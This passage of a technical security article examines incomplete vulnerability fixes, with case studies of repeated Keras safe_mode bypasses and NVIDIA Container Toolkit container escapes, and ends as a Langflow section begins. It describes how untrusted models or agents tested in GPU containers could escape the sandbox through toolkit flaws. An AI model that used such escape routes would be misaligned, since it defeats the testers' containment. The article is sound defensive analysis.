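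Same-day corrections, which Li and Paxson excluded, again explain part of the difference. But even without them, 80% of the incomplete fixes in the table had their last patch within 30 days. The database's links probably favour quick corrections, because those already exist when an analyst writes the record. Liu and colleagues probably found more of the slow ones, because they searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", and a mistake that a developer corrects within the hour rarely gets a public write-up.

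Li and Paxson's two medians also differ from each other, probably because users complain when a fix breaks their software, while an incomplete fix causes no visible trouble until somebody tries the attack again.

The kernel fix for CVE-2005-4881 is an extreme example. The kernel was sending messages that contained leftover memory, which could hold private data. The fix was supposed to clear the unused fields, but the developer cleared one padding field twice and never cleared its neighbour, whose name differed by one digit. The leak lasted another 1,564 days, more than four years. A test that filled memory with a known pattern and then checked every byte of the message would have caught the error.

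A faulty fix is often public well before most users hear about the vulnerability. In Li and Paxson's data, developers had committed patches for over half of the CVEs more than a week before disclosure, which gave attackers a head start.

### What public records miss

Before a failed fix can appear in these counts, someone has to notice the failure, a developer has to correct it in public, and someone has to connect the correction to the original CVE. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10% of fixes fail, that people notice half of the failures, and that half of those end up linked to the right record. The database would then show

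10% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%,

which is close to what Qi and colleagues found.

Sometimes the link is missing because the failure received its own CVE number. Liu and colleagues' 26 kernel cases cover 52 CVEs, typically one for the original flaw and one for the flaw that the fix left open or introduced. If each record links to one patch, anyone looking for failed fixes by counting CVEs with several patches will mistake such a pair for two successful fixes.

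This is probably why Qi and colleagues found no CVE issued after 2020 in which the first patch introduced a new vulnerability. They note that the date coincides with a stronger emphasis on the rules for assigning new CVE numbers. A change in how CVEs are recorded is a far more likely explanation than developers no longer making this mistake. The 0.5% is therefore probably an even worse undercount than the 2.6%.

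Developers also repair vulnerabilities without requesting a CVE. Liu and colleagues found an example while checking whether the fixes for 1,615 kernel CVEs had missed similar code elsewhere. In CVE-2015-9289, drivers for digital television hardware accepted messages of up to 15 bytes into a space that held six. The fix corrected the limit in several drivers but missed at least five others that had no limit. The maintainers later added the missing checks in an ordinary bug fix, so no vulnerability record shows that the first fix was incomplete.

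The same search found code that developers had added to the kernel in 2018 to support a processor family. They had copied it from older code that lacked a 2017 security fix. Liu and colleagues count this as an incomplete fix, though it is really a reintroduced flaw. Testing the 2017 fix more thoroughly could not have prevented it, but rerunning the fix's regression test on every new processor family might have.

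All of these studies rely on source code and a history of changes, and Li and Paxson warn that their findings might not apply to closed-source products. A company that runs its software on its own servers can replace a bad fix without telling anyone, and these studies can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

A third of the vulnerabilities in Li and Paxson's data had been in the code for more than three years before anyone fixed them. A flaw introduced by a 2024 fix could easily have been undiscovered in May 2025, when Qi and colleagues collected their data. Recent fixes will therefore look more reliable than they are. Liu and colleagues report that failed kernel fixes have declined since 2010, but for the same reason, this is weak evidence of better patching.

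In *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes*, Shimmi, Synovic and colleagues (2025) examined one project, the image-processing program ImageMagick, much more closely. They took 175 vulnerability fixes from one existing dataset and 225 from another, and traced later changes to the same lines. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether each later change repaired a new vulnerability that the earlier fix had caused, and checked its answers by hand. They found 81 pairs of fixes in which the later one repaired a vulnerability caused by the earlier one, and 76 of these pairs had a CVE.

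That would be about a fifth of the starting fixes, if the two datasets don't overlap and no fix appears in more than one pair. Qi and colleagues found only 119 bug-introducing fixes across all the projects in their data. Either the database misses most of these cases or Shimmi and colleagues count too many.

Shimmi and colleagues' own example suggests that their count is too high. The first fix for CVE-2018-11625 made an array in memory one element longer. Some images could still overflow it, and 313 days and six releases later, a developer made it longer again. The researchers describe the remaining overflow as a vulnerability that the first fix introduced. But adding an element to an array can't create an overflow that the shorter array didn't already have, so the first fix was incomplete, and the researchers had told the model to exclude incomplete fixes. Their 81 pairs may be more reliable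 as a count of failed fixes in general than of fixes that introduced new vulnerabilities.

Some records are wrong. For CVE-2022-2522, a flaw in the text editor Vim, the database links to a neighbouring change unrelated to the fix. When a user pointed this out, the developer replied, "I don't care much about the bookkeeping."

The count probably includes some faulty fixes that were corrected the same day, before any user had installed them. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysts, who had not developed the projects, may have misjudged some cases. The true rate of failed fixes that reached users could therefore be below 2.6%, although the count almost certainly leaves out more cases than it wrongly includes.

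### Rerunning attacks on patched software

Researchers can avoid much of this record-keeping problem by attacking the patched software themselves. *X.js*, an October 2026 benchmark of Node.js packages, reports such a test. The benchmark covers four classes of flaw, including ones that let an attacker run commands or reach files outside the intended folder. For 947 advisories, it had both a working proof of concept and a patched version to try it on, but 41 of the patched versions would not install or were no longer available. Among the remaining 906, the patch blocked the attack in 812 cases and failed to block it in 94, or about 10%.

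The team doesn't claim that all 94 were bad fixes, because an advisory may list the wrong version, such as the release just before the one that contained the fix. Only the two popular packages mentioned earlier, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week, were still vulnerable in their newest releases. For the rest, either the advisory was wrong or the developers had later corrected a failed fix, and the test doesn't show which. Either way, anyone who installed the exact version the advisory recommended was exposed.

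The team also did not test variants of the 812 blocked attacks, so the true share of incomplete fixes in this collection could be higher or lower than 10%.

This method needs a working attack for every flaw, and building one takes effort. It would take less work to use software that predicts from the patched code whether the flaw is still there. Qi and colleagues tried this with seven machine-learning detectors, which they trained on vulnerabilities that had needed only one patch. They then ran the detectors on code from the incomplete-fix cases, taken just before the final patch, when it was still vulnerable, and just after.

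All seven detectors had accuracies between 43% and 49%. Qi and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, which is a little unfair because the test contained 738 vulnerable samples and only 556 safe ones. A detector that called everything safe would have scored 43%, and five of the seven called almost everything safe. One of them, CodeBERT, flagged 10% of the vulnerable samples and 8% of the safe ones, so it could barely tell them apart but wasn't systematically wrong.

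Approval from such a detector gives a developer almost no evidence that a fix is complete. Qi and colleagues found that the models often gave the same verdict on a function before the first patch, between patches and after the last one, because each patch changed only a small part of the function. They left out large language models, which may have seen these public fixes during training, so their result doesn't show how well newer tools would do.

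Tools that search for copies of a known flaw did better. Qi and colleagues gave two of these tools the first patch for a flaw that existed in several places, then tested whether they could find the other places. FIRE found 52% of them and ReDebug found 17%. FIRE's result is well below the 90% its developers reported on a more general test, but a tool that finds half of the places a developer missed is still worth running before release.

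### What the counts show about AI frameworks

These studies provide little evidence about AI frameworks, and none counts failed updates to guardrails or model weights. TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for building and running models, is the only AI framework among the ten projects with the most fixes in Qi and colleagues' data. It had 384 CVEs with one patch and 31 with several, so 7.5% needed more than one. The share was 6.6% for all projects and 5.6% for the Linux kernel.

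Qi and colleagues don't say why 31 of TensorFlow's CVEs had several patches, so its slightly higher share doesn't show that its fixes fail more often. ImageMagick had several patches for 31% of its CVEs, which they attribute mainly to its developers maintaining several versions at once. That could also explain some or all of TensorFlow's 31 CVEs.

*X.js*, the Node.js benchmark, also counted how often a package received another advisory for the same class of flaw after a patch had blocked the earlier attack. In every year up to 2024, these repeats made up at most 10% of advisories. In 2026, with data through July, they made up 45%, or 125 of 278. One AI agent, OpenClaw, accounted for 50 of the repeats, but the share was still 34% without it. For repeats published since 2025, the median time since the previous advisory was 11 days for AI agents and tools and 2.8 years for other libraries.

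Such short gaps would be likely if developers were blocking the reported attack but leaving its variants open. They would also be likely if many people started examining a newly popular program at the same time and each found a different flaw. The team mentions AI-assisted bug hunting and AI-written code as possible causes, but says it can't establish either from its data. Finding out whether incomplete fixes explain the gaps would require reading each pair of advisories and checking whether the two flaws had the same root cause.

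## Keras safe mode: repeated fixes to one setting

Keras is a widely used Python library for building neural networks. Its advisories are detailed enough to show whether successive flaws had the same root cause. Its safe_mode setting is supposed to stop a saved model from running hidden code when someone loads it. Between March 2025 and July 2026, at least nine CVEs described ways to bypass this setting or cases where it had no effect.

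### Why loading a model can run code

A Keras model is built from layers, each performing one step of the calculation. Most layers are standard, so a saved model only has to record each layer's type, settings and weights. In the current .keras format, a text file inside the archive lists the layers, and the loader builds a Python object for each entry.

A Lambda layer lets a developer use any Python function as a layer. When the developer saves the model, Keras stores the function's compiled code in the file. An attacker can therefore put malicious code in a Lambda layer and upload the model to a sharing site. When someone loads the model, the code runs with the same permissions as the program that loaded it.

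With safe_mode on, which is the default, the loader rejects Lambda layers that contain embedded code. The documentation described only this protection, and only for the .keras format, although the name safe_mode suggests much more.

The embedded-code problem is CVE-2024-3660, which the CERT Coordination Center, a body that handles vulnerability reports, published on 16 April 2024. Keras already had safe_mode by then, although JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) presents it as a response to the CVE. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) explains that version 2.13 had the check and tells users of older versions to upgrade to 2.13.

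Google, which develops TensorFlow, didn't consider this a vulnerability. It had already warned in TensorFlow's security policy that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. CERT Coordination Center issued the CVE anyway to give users a reason to upgrade. It doubted that everyone downloading models from sharing sites understood the risk.

### Two fixes to the list of permitted functions

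A model file could also name a function already on the victim's computer, so attackers didn't need to embed code. Python's standard library includes functions that run system commands, and the loader would import one and call it as if it were part of the model. The safe_mode check looked for embedded code, so it missed these calls. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) dates the vulnerability to 11 March 2025 and lists it as affecting versions from 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.9.0.

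Keras version 3.9, released a week earlier on 4 March, limited the loader to importing functions from Keras itself and three related packages. On 12 March, JFrog showed that a model could still call Keras's own function for downloading files, with a web address and a destination folder of the attacker's choice. The new check allowed the function because it belonged to an approved package. Overwriting the right file this way can give an attacker control of the machine.

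This flaw is CVE-2025-8747. Its advisory, OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), appeared on 12 August, five months after JFrog's post, and lists version 3.11.0 as the fix. All four releases from 3.9.0 to 3.10.0 were vulnerable, so for much of those five months a published attack worked against the newest version of Keras.

The same gap allowed a more direct attack, CVE-2025-9906. Keras has a function that turns safe mode off. A model file could call that function early in loading and then repeat the original 2024 attack by loading a Lambda layer with embedded code.

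GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), dated 19 September, describes a flaw that Keras 3.11.0 had already fixed, not a way around that fix. The advisory links to the same code change as GitLab's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025), so one change fixed both flaws before the second became public.

According to Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), who found CVE-2025-9906, version 3.11.0 began requiring anything a file names to be a type of object that Keras is designed to save, such as a layer. It also began blocking several internal functions by name (*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*).

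### Files and layers that the checks missed

Keras can still load models in an older format, .h5. For these files, the loader called an older routine without passing on the safe_mode setting. A user who set safe_mode=True got no protection and no warning, and the 2024 attack worked unchanged. This vulnerability, CVE-2025-9905, was published on 19 September 2025 and fixed in version 3.11.3.

CERT Coordination Center had publicly reported 17 months earlier that Keras did not check .h5 files, and the documentation said safe mode applied only to the newer format. But OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) argues convincingly that silently ignoring a security setting is a flaw even when the documentation mentions the limit. The reporter asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

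The reporter proposed that Keras raise an error whenever someone tried to load an .h5 file with safe_mode on. Since safe_mode is on by default, users would have had to turn it off to load any .h5 file. Keras instead extended safe_mode's restrictions to .h5 files, which affects only those with unsafe content. That was the better choice, because people who routinely turn off a safety setting to open harmless files will also have it off when they open a malicious one.

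Other flaws came from layers that do their own loading. One layer, TorchModuleWrapper, holds a PyTorch model inside a Keras model and stores it with pickle, the format behind the torch.load problem. NVD's *CVE-2025-49655 Detail* describes how a malicious file could run code through this layer even with safe mode on. The affected versions start at 3.11.0, the release with the previous fix, but there is no evidence that the fix caused the flaw. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), the company reported the flaw on 30 July 2025 and Keras published a fix two weeks later.

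In October 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025) described a similar problem with StringLookup, a layer that uses a vocabulary list. An attacker could set the list's location to a private file on the user's computer or to a web address. Keras fixed this in 3.12.0.

### New cases in 2026

In April 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* reported that TFSMLayer, which loads a second model in a TensorFlow format, would load an attacker's model even with safe mode on. Malicious code in that model ran when the user made a prediction, not when the model loaded. Keras fixed this in 3.13.2.

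The next flaw, CVE-2026-12481, again let code embedded in Lambda layers run. The safe_mode setting can be on, off or unset. The main loading function turns it on by default, but other functions that rebuild or copy individual layers may leave it unset, which Keras treated as off. According to Corgea's *CVE-2026-12481*, version 3.15.0 keeps the protection on unless someone explicitly turns it off.

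Corgea, a security company, identifies 3.14.0 and 3.14.1 as the affected versions. DevGuard's *GHSA-5gwj-m78q-7pq3* (2026) lists all versions before 3.12.3 and those from 3.13.0 up to 3.15.0. Users should go by the wider range, because Corgea's evidence comes from the source code of the 3.14 releases and doesn't show that earlier versions are safe.

CVE-2026-12484 followed on 19 July, sixteen days after that CVE, and was the same mistake in TorchModuleWrapper. Miggo's *CVE-2025-49655* explains that the 2025 fix stopped this layer from loading when safe mode was active. If the setting was unset, the layer still loaded the pickle data.

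OSV's record for this flaw, *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026), describes version 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but its version list gives 3.15.0 as the fix. Anyone running 3.15.0 would have to read the code or test it to find out whether it is vulnerable.

### Why each fix left something open

A model file determines which objects Keras builds and which settings it gives them, and each fix limited what an attacker could choose. The original safe mode blocked embedded code, version 3.9 blocked functions from unrelated packages, and version 3.11.0 blocked functions that were not parts of a model.

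That still left ordinary layers with dangerous settings. Checking layer names would not have caught StringLookup, because it is a legitimate layer and the danger was in the path the attacker supplied. Keras has to check what each layer does with its settings, and any new layer that can open a file may bring the problem back.

The .h5 and "unset" flaws arose even though Keras had a suitable check by then. One route into the loader skipped the check, and another gave it the wrong value. A better list of permitted functions would not have prevented either flaw. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had a similar problem with a second entry point.

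### Blocklists, allowlists and data-only formats

A blocklist rejects functions known to be dangerous and permits everything else, so existing models mostly keep working. But the developers have to think of every dangerous function before an attacker does, and any function they add later is allowed by default. The advisory for CVE-2025-8747 suggested auditing all four approved packages and blocking any function that would be useful to an attacker. The developers would have to repeat that audit with every release.

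An allowlist blocks everything except approved items. The 3.9 fix was an allowlist, but it approved whole packages, including functions that no model needs. Approving individual layer types is much safer, but models with unusual or custom layers won't load until the user approves those layers, and users may not know how to judge them.

Skops, a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn toolkit, relies on this kind of approval. It asks users to review any types it doesn't already trust. Digregorio and colleagues found that Skops checked some fields in the file but used others to decide what to run. An attacker could bypass the allowlist by showing the user a harmless type while the loader called a dangerous function.

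A data-only format avoids most of these problems because it has no way to name an arbitrary function. The simplest version stores only the weights, so the user must get the code for the model's structure elsewhere, and that code can also be malicious. Storing only the weights works well if the code comes from a trusted library and only the weights come from a stranger.

ONNX, a format that many frameworks can read, also stores the model's structure, but only as a combination of predefined operations. Digregorio and colleagues note that this makes it suitable for running a finished model but much less flexible for further training. Many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX. These limitations are acceptable for someone who only wants to run a stranger's model, but a researcher who wants to modify the model may have to load code.

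Strict formats and new defaults also don't protect people who don't upgrade. After version 3.9.0 came out, Digregorio and colleagues found that 2.x versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most 3.x releases. Downloads are a rough measure, since automated systems fetch the same version repeatedly, but many users were evidently still on old versions.

### Which tests would have caught each flaw

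Each fix would have passed a rerun of the previous proof of concept. The attack with embedded code failed once safe_mode existed, and the attack with a standard Python function failed in version 3.9. Both results were correct, but neither test checked Keras's own download function.

| Flaw | Fixed in | Test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550: functions from outside Keras | 3.9.0 | Name a harmless function from another package and check that the loader rejects it |
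| CVE-2025-8747: Keras's download function | 3.11.0 | Try every function in the approved packages and check that the loader accepts only parts of a model |
| CVE-2025-9906: turning safe mode off | 3.11.0 | Check that no model file can change the safe_mode setting |
| CVE-2025-9905: .h5 files | 3.11.3 | Save the embedded-code test in every format that Keras can load |
| CVE-2025-49655: PyTorch models inside Keras models | 3.11.3 | Put a harmless pickle test in every layer that can store pickle data |
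| CVE-2025-12058: vocabulary files | 3.12.0 | Point every setting that accepts a path to a marker file outside the model and watch for attempts to read it |
| CVE-2026-1462: a second model | 3.13.2 | Have the model refer to an outside model with a harmless marker, then load it and make a prediction |
| CVE-2026-12481 and CVE-2026-12484: unset safe mode | 3.15.0, though the record for the latter is unclear | Rebuild each risky layer through every public function with safe mode on, off and unset |

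Testers would have found the .h5 flaw and CVE-2026-12481 if they had tried the original embedded-code attack in every file format and through every function that can rebuild a layer. They should therefore run old proofs of concept in all of these ways, although finding the other flaws required new test files.

Most of these tests check for particular mistakes. Keras could also run a broader test in a sandbox that records whether loading or using a model starts a program, contacts a network address, or touches a file outside the model. Automated tools could generate thousands of model files with different layers and settings, and any such action with safe mode on would count as a failure. This could catch ways around safe mode that nobody had thought of, but it would miss any combination of settings the tools never generated.

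### What users thought safe mode did

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model was 4.5 with safe_mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about hidden code running was 44 with safe_mode off and eight with it on. Four of those eight were security specialists, and the other four were among the 44 participants from other fields.

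Some of that extra comfort was justified, since safe mode does block a real attack, but blocking one attack shouldn't remove nearly all concern about the others. The survey was small and recruited participants partly through social media. It measured how people felt rather than which files they later loaded, so it can't show that anyone took a risk because of the setting.

Model-sharing sites can give similar false assurance. Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own attack files to Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, with its permission. None of the site's scanners supported the Skops format, so the site labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" when "Not checked" would have been more accurate. It also labeled harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer "Unsafe".

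When the researchers reported the .h5 flaw, Google's security team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told them that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The team added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who then fixed the flaw. Users therefore had a setting that the Keras developers kept repairing but Google's security team advised against relying on.

A narrower name than "safe", such as "block embedded Lambda code", would have made the setting's original promise much clearer and easier to test. Users should leave the setting on, but load strangers' models only in a sandbox.

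## NVIDIA Container Toolkit: a feature removed for security and brought back

Sandboxes for untrusted models are often containers, and containers that need a graphics processor (GPU) usually get access to one through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Between September 2024 and July 2025, NVIDIA fixed three serious flaws in the toolkit, each of which could let software inside a container take over the host machine. The second flaw existed because the first fix was incomplete. To fix it, NVIDIA disabled a feature that some users depended on, and its replacement probably exposed more users to the third flaw.

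### How a container gets access to a GPU

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. It runs as ordinary processes on a host machine. The host's kernel restricts which files, devices and other processes they can access. Containers start quickly and need little extra memory, so cloud companies can run many customers' containers on one host and share its expensive GPUs among them.

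To use an NVIDIA GPU, a program needs libraries that match the host's driver, the software that controls the GPU. The right libraries differ between machines, so the toolkit adds them when the container starts. Wiz, a cloud security company, points out that the toolkit does this from the host, before key restrictions on the container are in force. A program with full control of the host therefore briefly handles files that an untrusted person may have chosen.

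An untrusted model or agent being tested in a container usually needs the toolkit if it needs a GPU, so a flaw in the toolkit can let it escape the sandbox. An attacker who controls the host can read the data of every other test on it and remove any network restrictions the testers set up there.

The toolkit has two main modes. In legacy mode, the default before version 1.18.0 according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, it works out what to add as each container starts. In Container Device Interface (CDI) mode, it follows a standard specification that lists the devices, files and start-up programs to add.

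### The first fix left a race open

In the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked a file path in the container and used it a moment later. The path could be a symbolic link, which points to another location, and an attacker could redirect the link after the check so that the toolkit approved a harmless location but used one on the host. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or a race, because the attacker has to make the change within a very short interval. The flaw did not affect CDI mode, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024).

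NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2024) credits three Wiz researchers with discovering the flaw and lists version 1.16.2 as the fix. SecurityWeek's *Trend Micro Flags Incomplete Nvidia Patch That Leaves AI Containers Exposed* puts the severity at 9 out of 10 and cites a Wiz estimate that the flaw threatened more than 35% of cloud environments with NVIDIA GPUs.

Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, explains why the fix was incomplete. The fix restricted mounts, which make a file or folder from one place appear in another, if their source was a symbolic link. But Lei Wang, a researcher at Huawei, found that an attacker could still bypass the restriction by exploiting a race condition.

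The remaining gap was in the toolkit's support for CUDA forward compatibility. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general-purpose programs on GPUs. Forward compatibility lets a container built with a new version of CUDA run on a host with an older driver, using extra libraries that the developer packs into the container. The toolkit mounted these libraries from their own folder in the container into the folder where programs normally look for libraries. The container's builder controlled the source of that mount and could make the toolkit mount a folder from the host instead.

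The attacker could only read the mounted folder, but that was enough for a full takeover. *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, by Trend Micro, another security company, explains that the host's files include the channel that accepts commands for managing containers. Trend Micro also found the gap while reviewing the 2024 patch. Anyone who had installed that patch and kept the default settings remained vulnerable until version 1.17.4.

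When a flaw depends on timing, a proof of concept that fails once against the patched toolkit is weak evidence that the fix works. Testers can avoid relying on chance by building a version of the toolkit that pauses between the check and the mount, then changing the path during the pause. If the toolkit mounts the new location, the fix has failed.

### Version 1.17.4 switched the feature off

In version 1.17.4, NVIDIA stopped the toolkit from mounting the compatibility libraries by default, rather than trying to write a better check. This was safer because without a mount there is no race condition for an attacker to exploit.

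It also broke some programs, as NVIDIA had warned in its entry for CVE-2025-23359 (GCVE, 2025). NVIDIA offered users two ways to get compatibility back. They could turn on a setting that restored the mount but removed the protection, or they could tell their programs where to find the libraries, which might cause problems on hosts with newer drivers.

One team upgraded to meet its deadlines for security updates, and its distributed training, in which several machines train a model together, stopped working. alexeldeib (2025), in *intended behavior for >=1.17.4 for distributed training workloads with CVE fixes?*, explains that the team's machines could have different drivers. Before the upgrade, every container used its own copy of a central CUDA library, so all the machines had the same version. Afterwards, each container used the host's copy, and one machine could reject GPU code from another.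 alexeldeib later wondered whether the team should have relied on the old behavior, since programs that used higher-level libraries did not seem to fail.

AWS also tells customers who bring their own containers to its SageMaker AI service to change how they set up the compatibility libraries.

Users notice a missing feature at once, unlike an open vulnerability, so they press for its return. Some will turn the unsafe setting back on or stay on an old version, so the fix doesn't protect them. NVIDIA therefore had a security reason as well as a commercial one to restore compatibility quickly. Evan Lezar, an NVIDIA engineer, told alexeldeib that the company knew it had broken a "contract" with users and that the decision "was not taken lightly".

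### Version 1.17.5 brought it back through a new hook

*Add CUDA forward compatibility hook* (Lezar, 2025) restored compatibility by adding a hook, a program that runs automatically at a set point in a container's life. If the container's compatibility libraries are newer than the host's driver, this hook, called enable-cuda-compat, writes a small file in the container that makes programs use those libraries. A second hook, update-ldcache, then updates the container's index of libraries.

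Before this release, alexeldeib had asked how NVIDIA could restore the old behaviour without restoring the vulnerability. Lezar replied that the new hook only creates a file and mounts nothing, so it was not open to the races behind the two earlier CVEs. As far as anyone has shown, he was right. But his reasoning ruled out only the known flaws, and the hook was a new privileged program with its own inputs.

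One of those inputs was its environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts. Some of them can make a program load extra code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that hooks of this type inherit variables from the container image unless the toolkit explicitly prevents it. Whoever built the image could therefore run code of their choice with full privileges on the host. Wiz reported this vulnerability, CVE-2025-23266, to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin.

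### How much of CVE-2025-23266 came from the restored feature

NVIDIA's July bulletin is the best evidence on this, but it contains an ambiguous phrase. The copy in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) lists all versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, with the bracketed note "CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5". This seems to mean that before 1.17.5, the flaw affected only CDI mode. If so, the flaw is older than the compatibility hook and can't have come entirely from it.

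The technical accounts support this reading. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to how the toolkit starts hooks in general. kidbomb's independent analysis, *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, shows that update-ldcache had the same weakness as the new hook. NVIDIA lists update-ldcache as changed, not introduced, in 1.17.5, so the hook existed before then and could explain why older versions were vulnerable in CDI mode.

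Lezar's change added both hooks to legacy mode in version 1.17.5. The natural reading of the bulletin is that legacy mode is vulnerable starting with that same version. NVIDIA also suggested switching off the compatibility hook as a stopgap.

The restored feature therefore very probably spread an existing mistake to legacy mode, which was the default at the time, though NVIDIA has not said this directly. If so, an operator in legacy mode who upgraded from 1.17.4 to 1.17.5 regained compatibility but also gave containers a new way to take over the host. The security fix in 1.17.4 was sound, and the new exposure came from the replacement for the feature it removed.

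Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* interprets the bracketed phrase the other way, as the wording allows, and treats CDI mode as safe in versions after 1.17.5. If that is correct, the bulletin no longer shows that legacy mode was safe before 1.17.5, and the main evidence against the restored feature would be Lezar's code change. But Lezar also added the new hook to the specifications that CDI mode uses, and the release notes for 1.17.5 give no reason why CDI mode would have become safe. Red Hat may be right about its own product, which it says does not rely on the compatibility hook. Other users of CDI mode would be safer assuming that they need 1.17.8.

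The table follows the natural reading of the bulletin.

| Toolkit version | Race in the compatibility mounts, legacy mode | CVE-2025-23266, legacy mode | CVE-2025-23266, CDI mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.16.1 | Vulnerable | Not affected | Vulnerable |
| 1.16.2 to 1.17.3 | Vulnerable despite the first fix | Not affected | Vulnerable |
| 1.17.4 | Vulnerable only if the user restores the mount | Not affected | Vulnerable |
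| 1.17.5 and 1.17.6 | As in 1.17.4 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 1.17.7 | As in 1.17.4 | Vulnerable, perhaps only if the user turns the hook on | Vulnerable |
| 1.17.8 | As in 1.17.4 | Fixed | Fixed |

The entry for 1.17.7 is uncertain because that version handled compatibility differently by default. kidbomb had to turn the hook on by hand to reproduce the attack, but NVIDIA lists the version as affected without mentioning this. Version 1.17.7 also had a bug that caused failures in certain setups. NVIDIA advised anyone affected by the bug to stay on 1.17.6, which had the vulnerable hook on by default, until the next release.

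### A fix that looks like a debugging option

The fix in 1.17.8 is easy to miss because NVIDIA describes the version as a bugfix release and mentions no CVE in the release notes. In the relevant line, NVIDIA says only that hooks now have an environment variable for debugging. As kidbomb explains, each hook now has its own explicit list of variables and no longer inherits the container's. The debugging variable matters because it is on that list, regardless of its value.

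The fix needs a regression test because a developer could later remove this apparently unimportant variable and reopen the flaw. The test could start a container whose image sets a harmless, made-up variable, then check that none of the toolkit's hooks receive it. The same test would have caught the flaw before 1.17.5 came out, but to write it, somebody would have had to think of environment variables as a means of attack.

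A security review of the replacement should have started from that question. Reviewers would list everything the container can influence while the hook runs, including files, links and environment variables, and ask what an attacker could do by controlling each one. The July bulletin also included CVE-2025-23267, a separate flaw in how update-ldcache follows links. NVIDIA had changed that hook in 1.17.5 and 1.17.7, the second time explicitly to improve its security, without fixing either flaw.

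Lezar proposed the change for the 1.17 series on 27 February 2025 and merged it the next day, after ten automated checks had passed. It was a copy of an earlier change, so NVIDIA may have reviewed the code for longer than a day. A much longer review would also have been risky, because users who needed compatibility would have been more tempted to turn the unsafe mount back on.

NVIDIA could have reduced this conflict by releasing the hook disabled by default. Users who needed compatibility could have turned it on, while everyone else in legacy mode would have avoided the new exposure. Lezar argued that the toolkit should include a mechanism because users could not manage the libraries themselves at scale. That is a good reason to provide the hook, but a weaker reason to run it by default before it had been in use for a while.

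### What a virtual machine adds

Wiz argues that containers are not a strong security barrier and should always be combined with at least one that is, such as virtualization, especially when several customers share a machine. Wiz sells cloud security, but the toolkit's history supports its argument. Operators who used legacy mode and installed every update promptly were still vulnerable to one of the three flaws for much of the ten months from September 2024.

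More flaws have appeared since. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another time-of-check to time-of-use race in versions up to 1.19.0. NVIDIA fixed it in 1.19.1. Red Hat's *Bug 2496027 (CVE-2026-24260)* (2026), dated 1 July 2026, rates it as high severity. There is no evidence that it shares a root cause with the earlier races, but operators should expect the toolkit to have other undiscovered flaws.

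A virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware, which a program called a hypervisor provides. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, the toolkit runs there too, and the "host" that its hooks control is only that virtual machine. An attacker who exploited CVE-2025-23266 would take over the virtual machine but would need a second flaw, for example in the hypervisor, to reach another customer. In a test sandbox, the tester can also delete the virtual machine after each run, along with anything an escaped program left behind.

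Virtual machines protect customers from each other only if each customer has a separate one. Ten customers' containers in one virtual machine are no safer from each other than they would be on one physical machine. A virtual machine also doesn't replace the limits on passwords and network connections that any sandbox needs.

Virtual machines need memory for their own operating systems and usually start more slowly than containers. Operators also often have to assign each virtual machine a whole GPU or a fixed share of one, which leaves more GPU capacity idle. Direct access to a GPU exposes physical hardware to attackers, so these virtual machines provide somewhat weaker isolation than those without a GPU.

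Whether this is worth doing depends mostly on who can run code in the containers. Red Hat rates CVE-2025-23266 as "Important" rather than "Critical", mainly because of what an attacker needs before exploiting it. According to Zero Day Initiative, the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine with low privileges. That is a real obstacle on a company server that runs only the company's own containers, so prompt updates may be enough there. But a cloud service that runs customers' containers gives that ability to any attacker who becomes a customer, and a sandbox for untrusted models gives it to the models. In both cases, each customer or test should have its own virtual machine.

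## Langflow: the same flaw at a second entry point

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents and chatbots by connecting components on a screen. Users can rewrite the Python code behind each component, and Langflow runs it on the server without a sandbox. In March 2025, the developers added a login check to one part of the server that had let anyone run code. A year later, attackers were running code through another part, which had to work without a login. In July 2026, IBM disclosed that Langflow's default settings gave an administrator's login to anyone who requested one, so the 2025 check had never protected servers that used those settings.

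### The 2025 fix added a login check

Langflow lets anyone with an account run code on the server, which Sunkavally (2025) calls "remote code execution as a feature" in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. His employer, the security company Horizon3, found that people without an account could also run code there.

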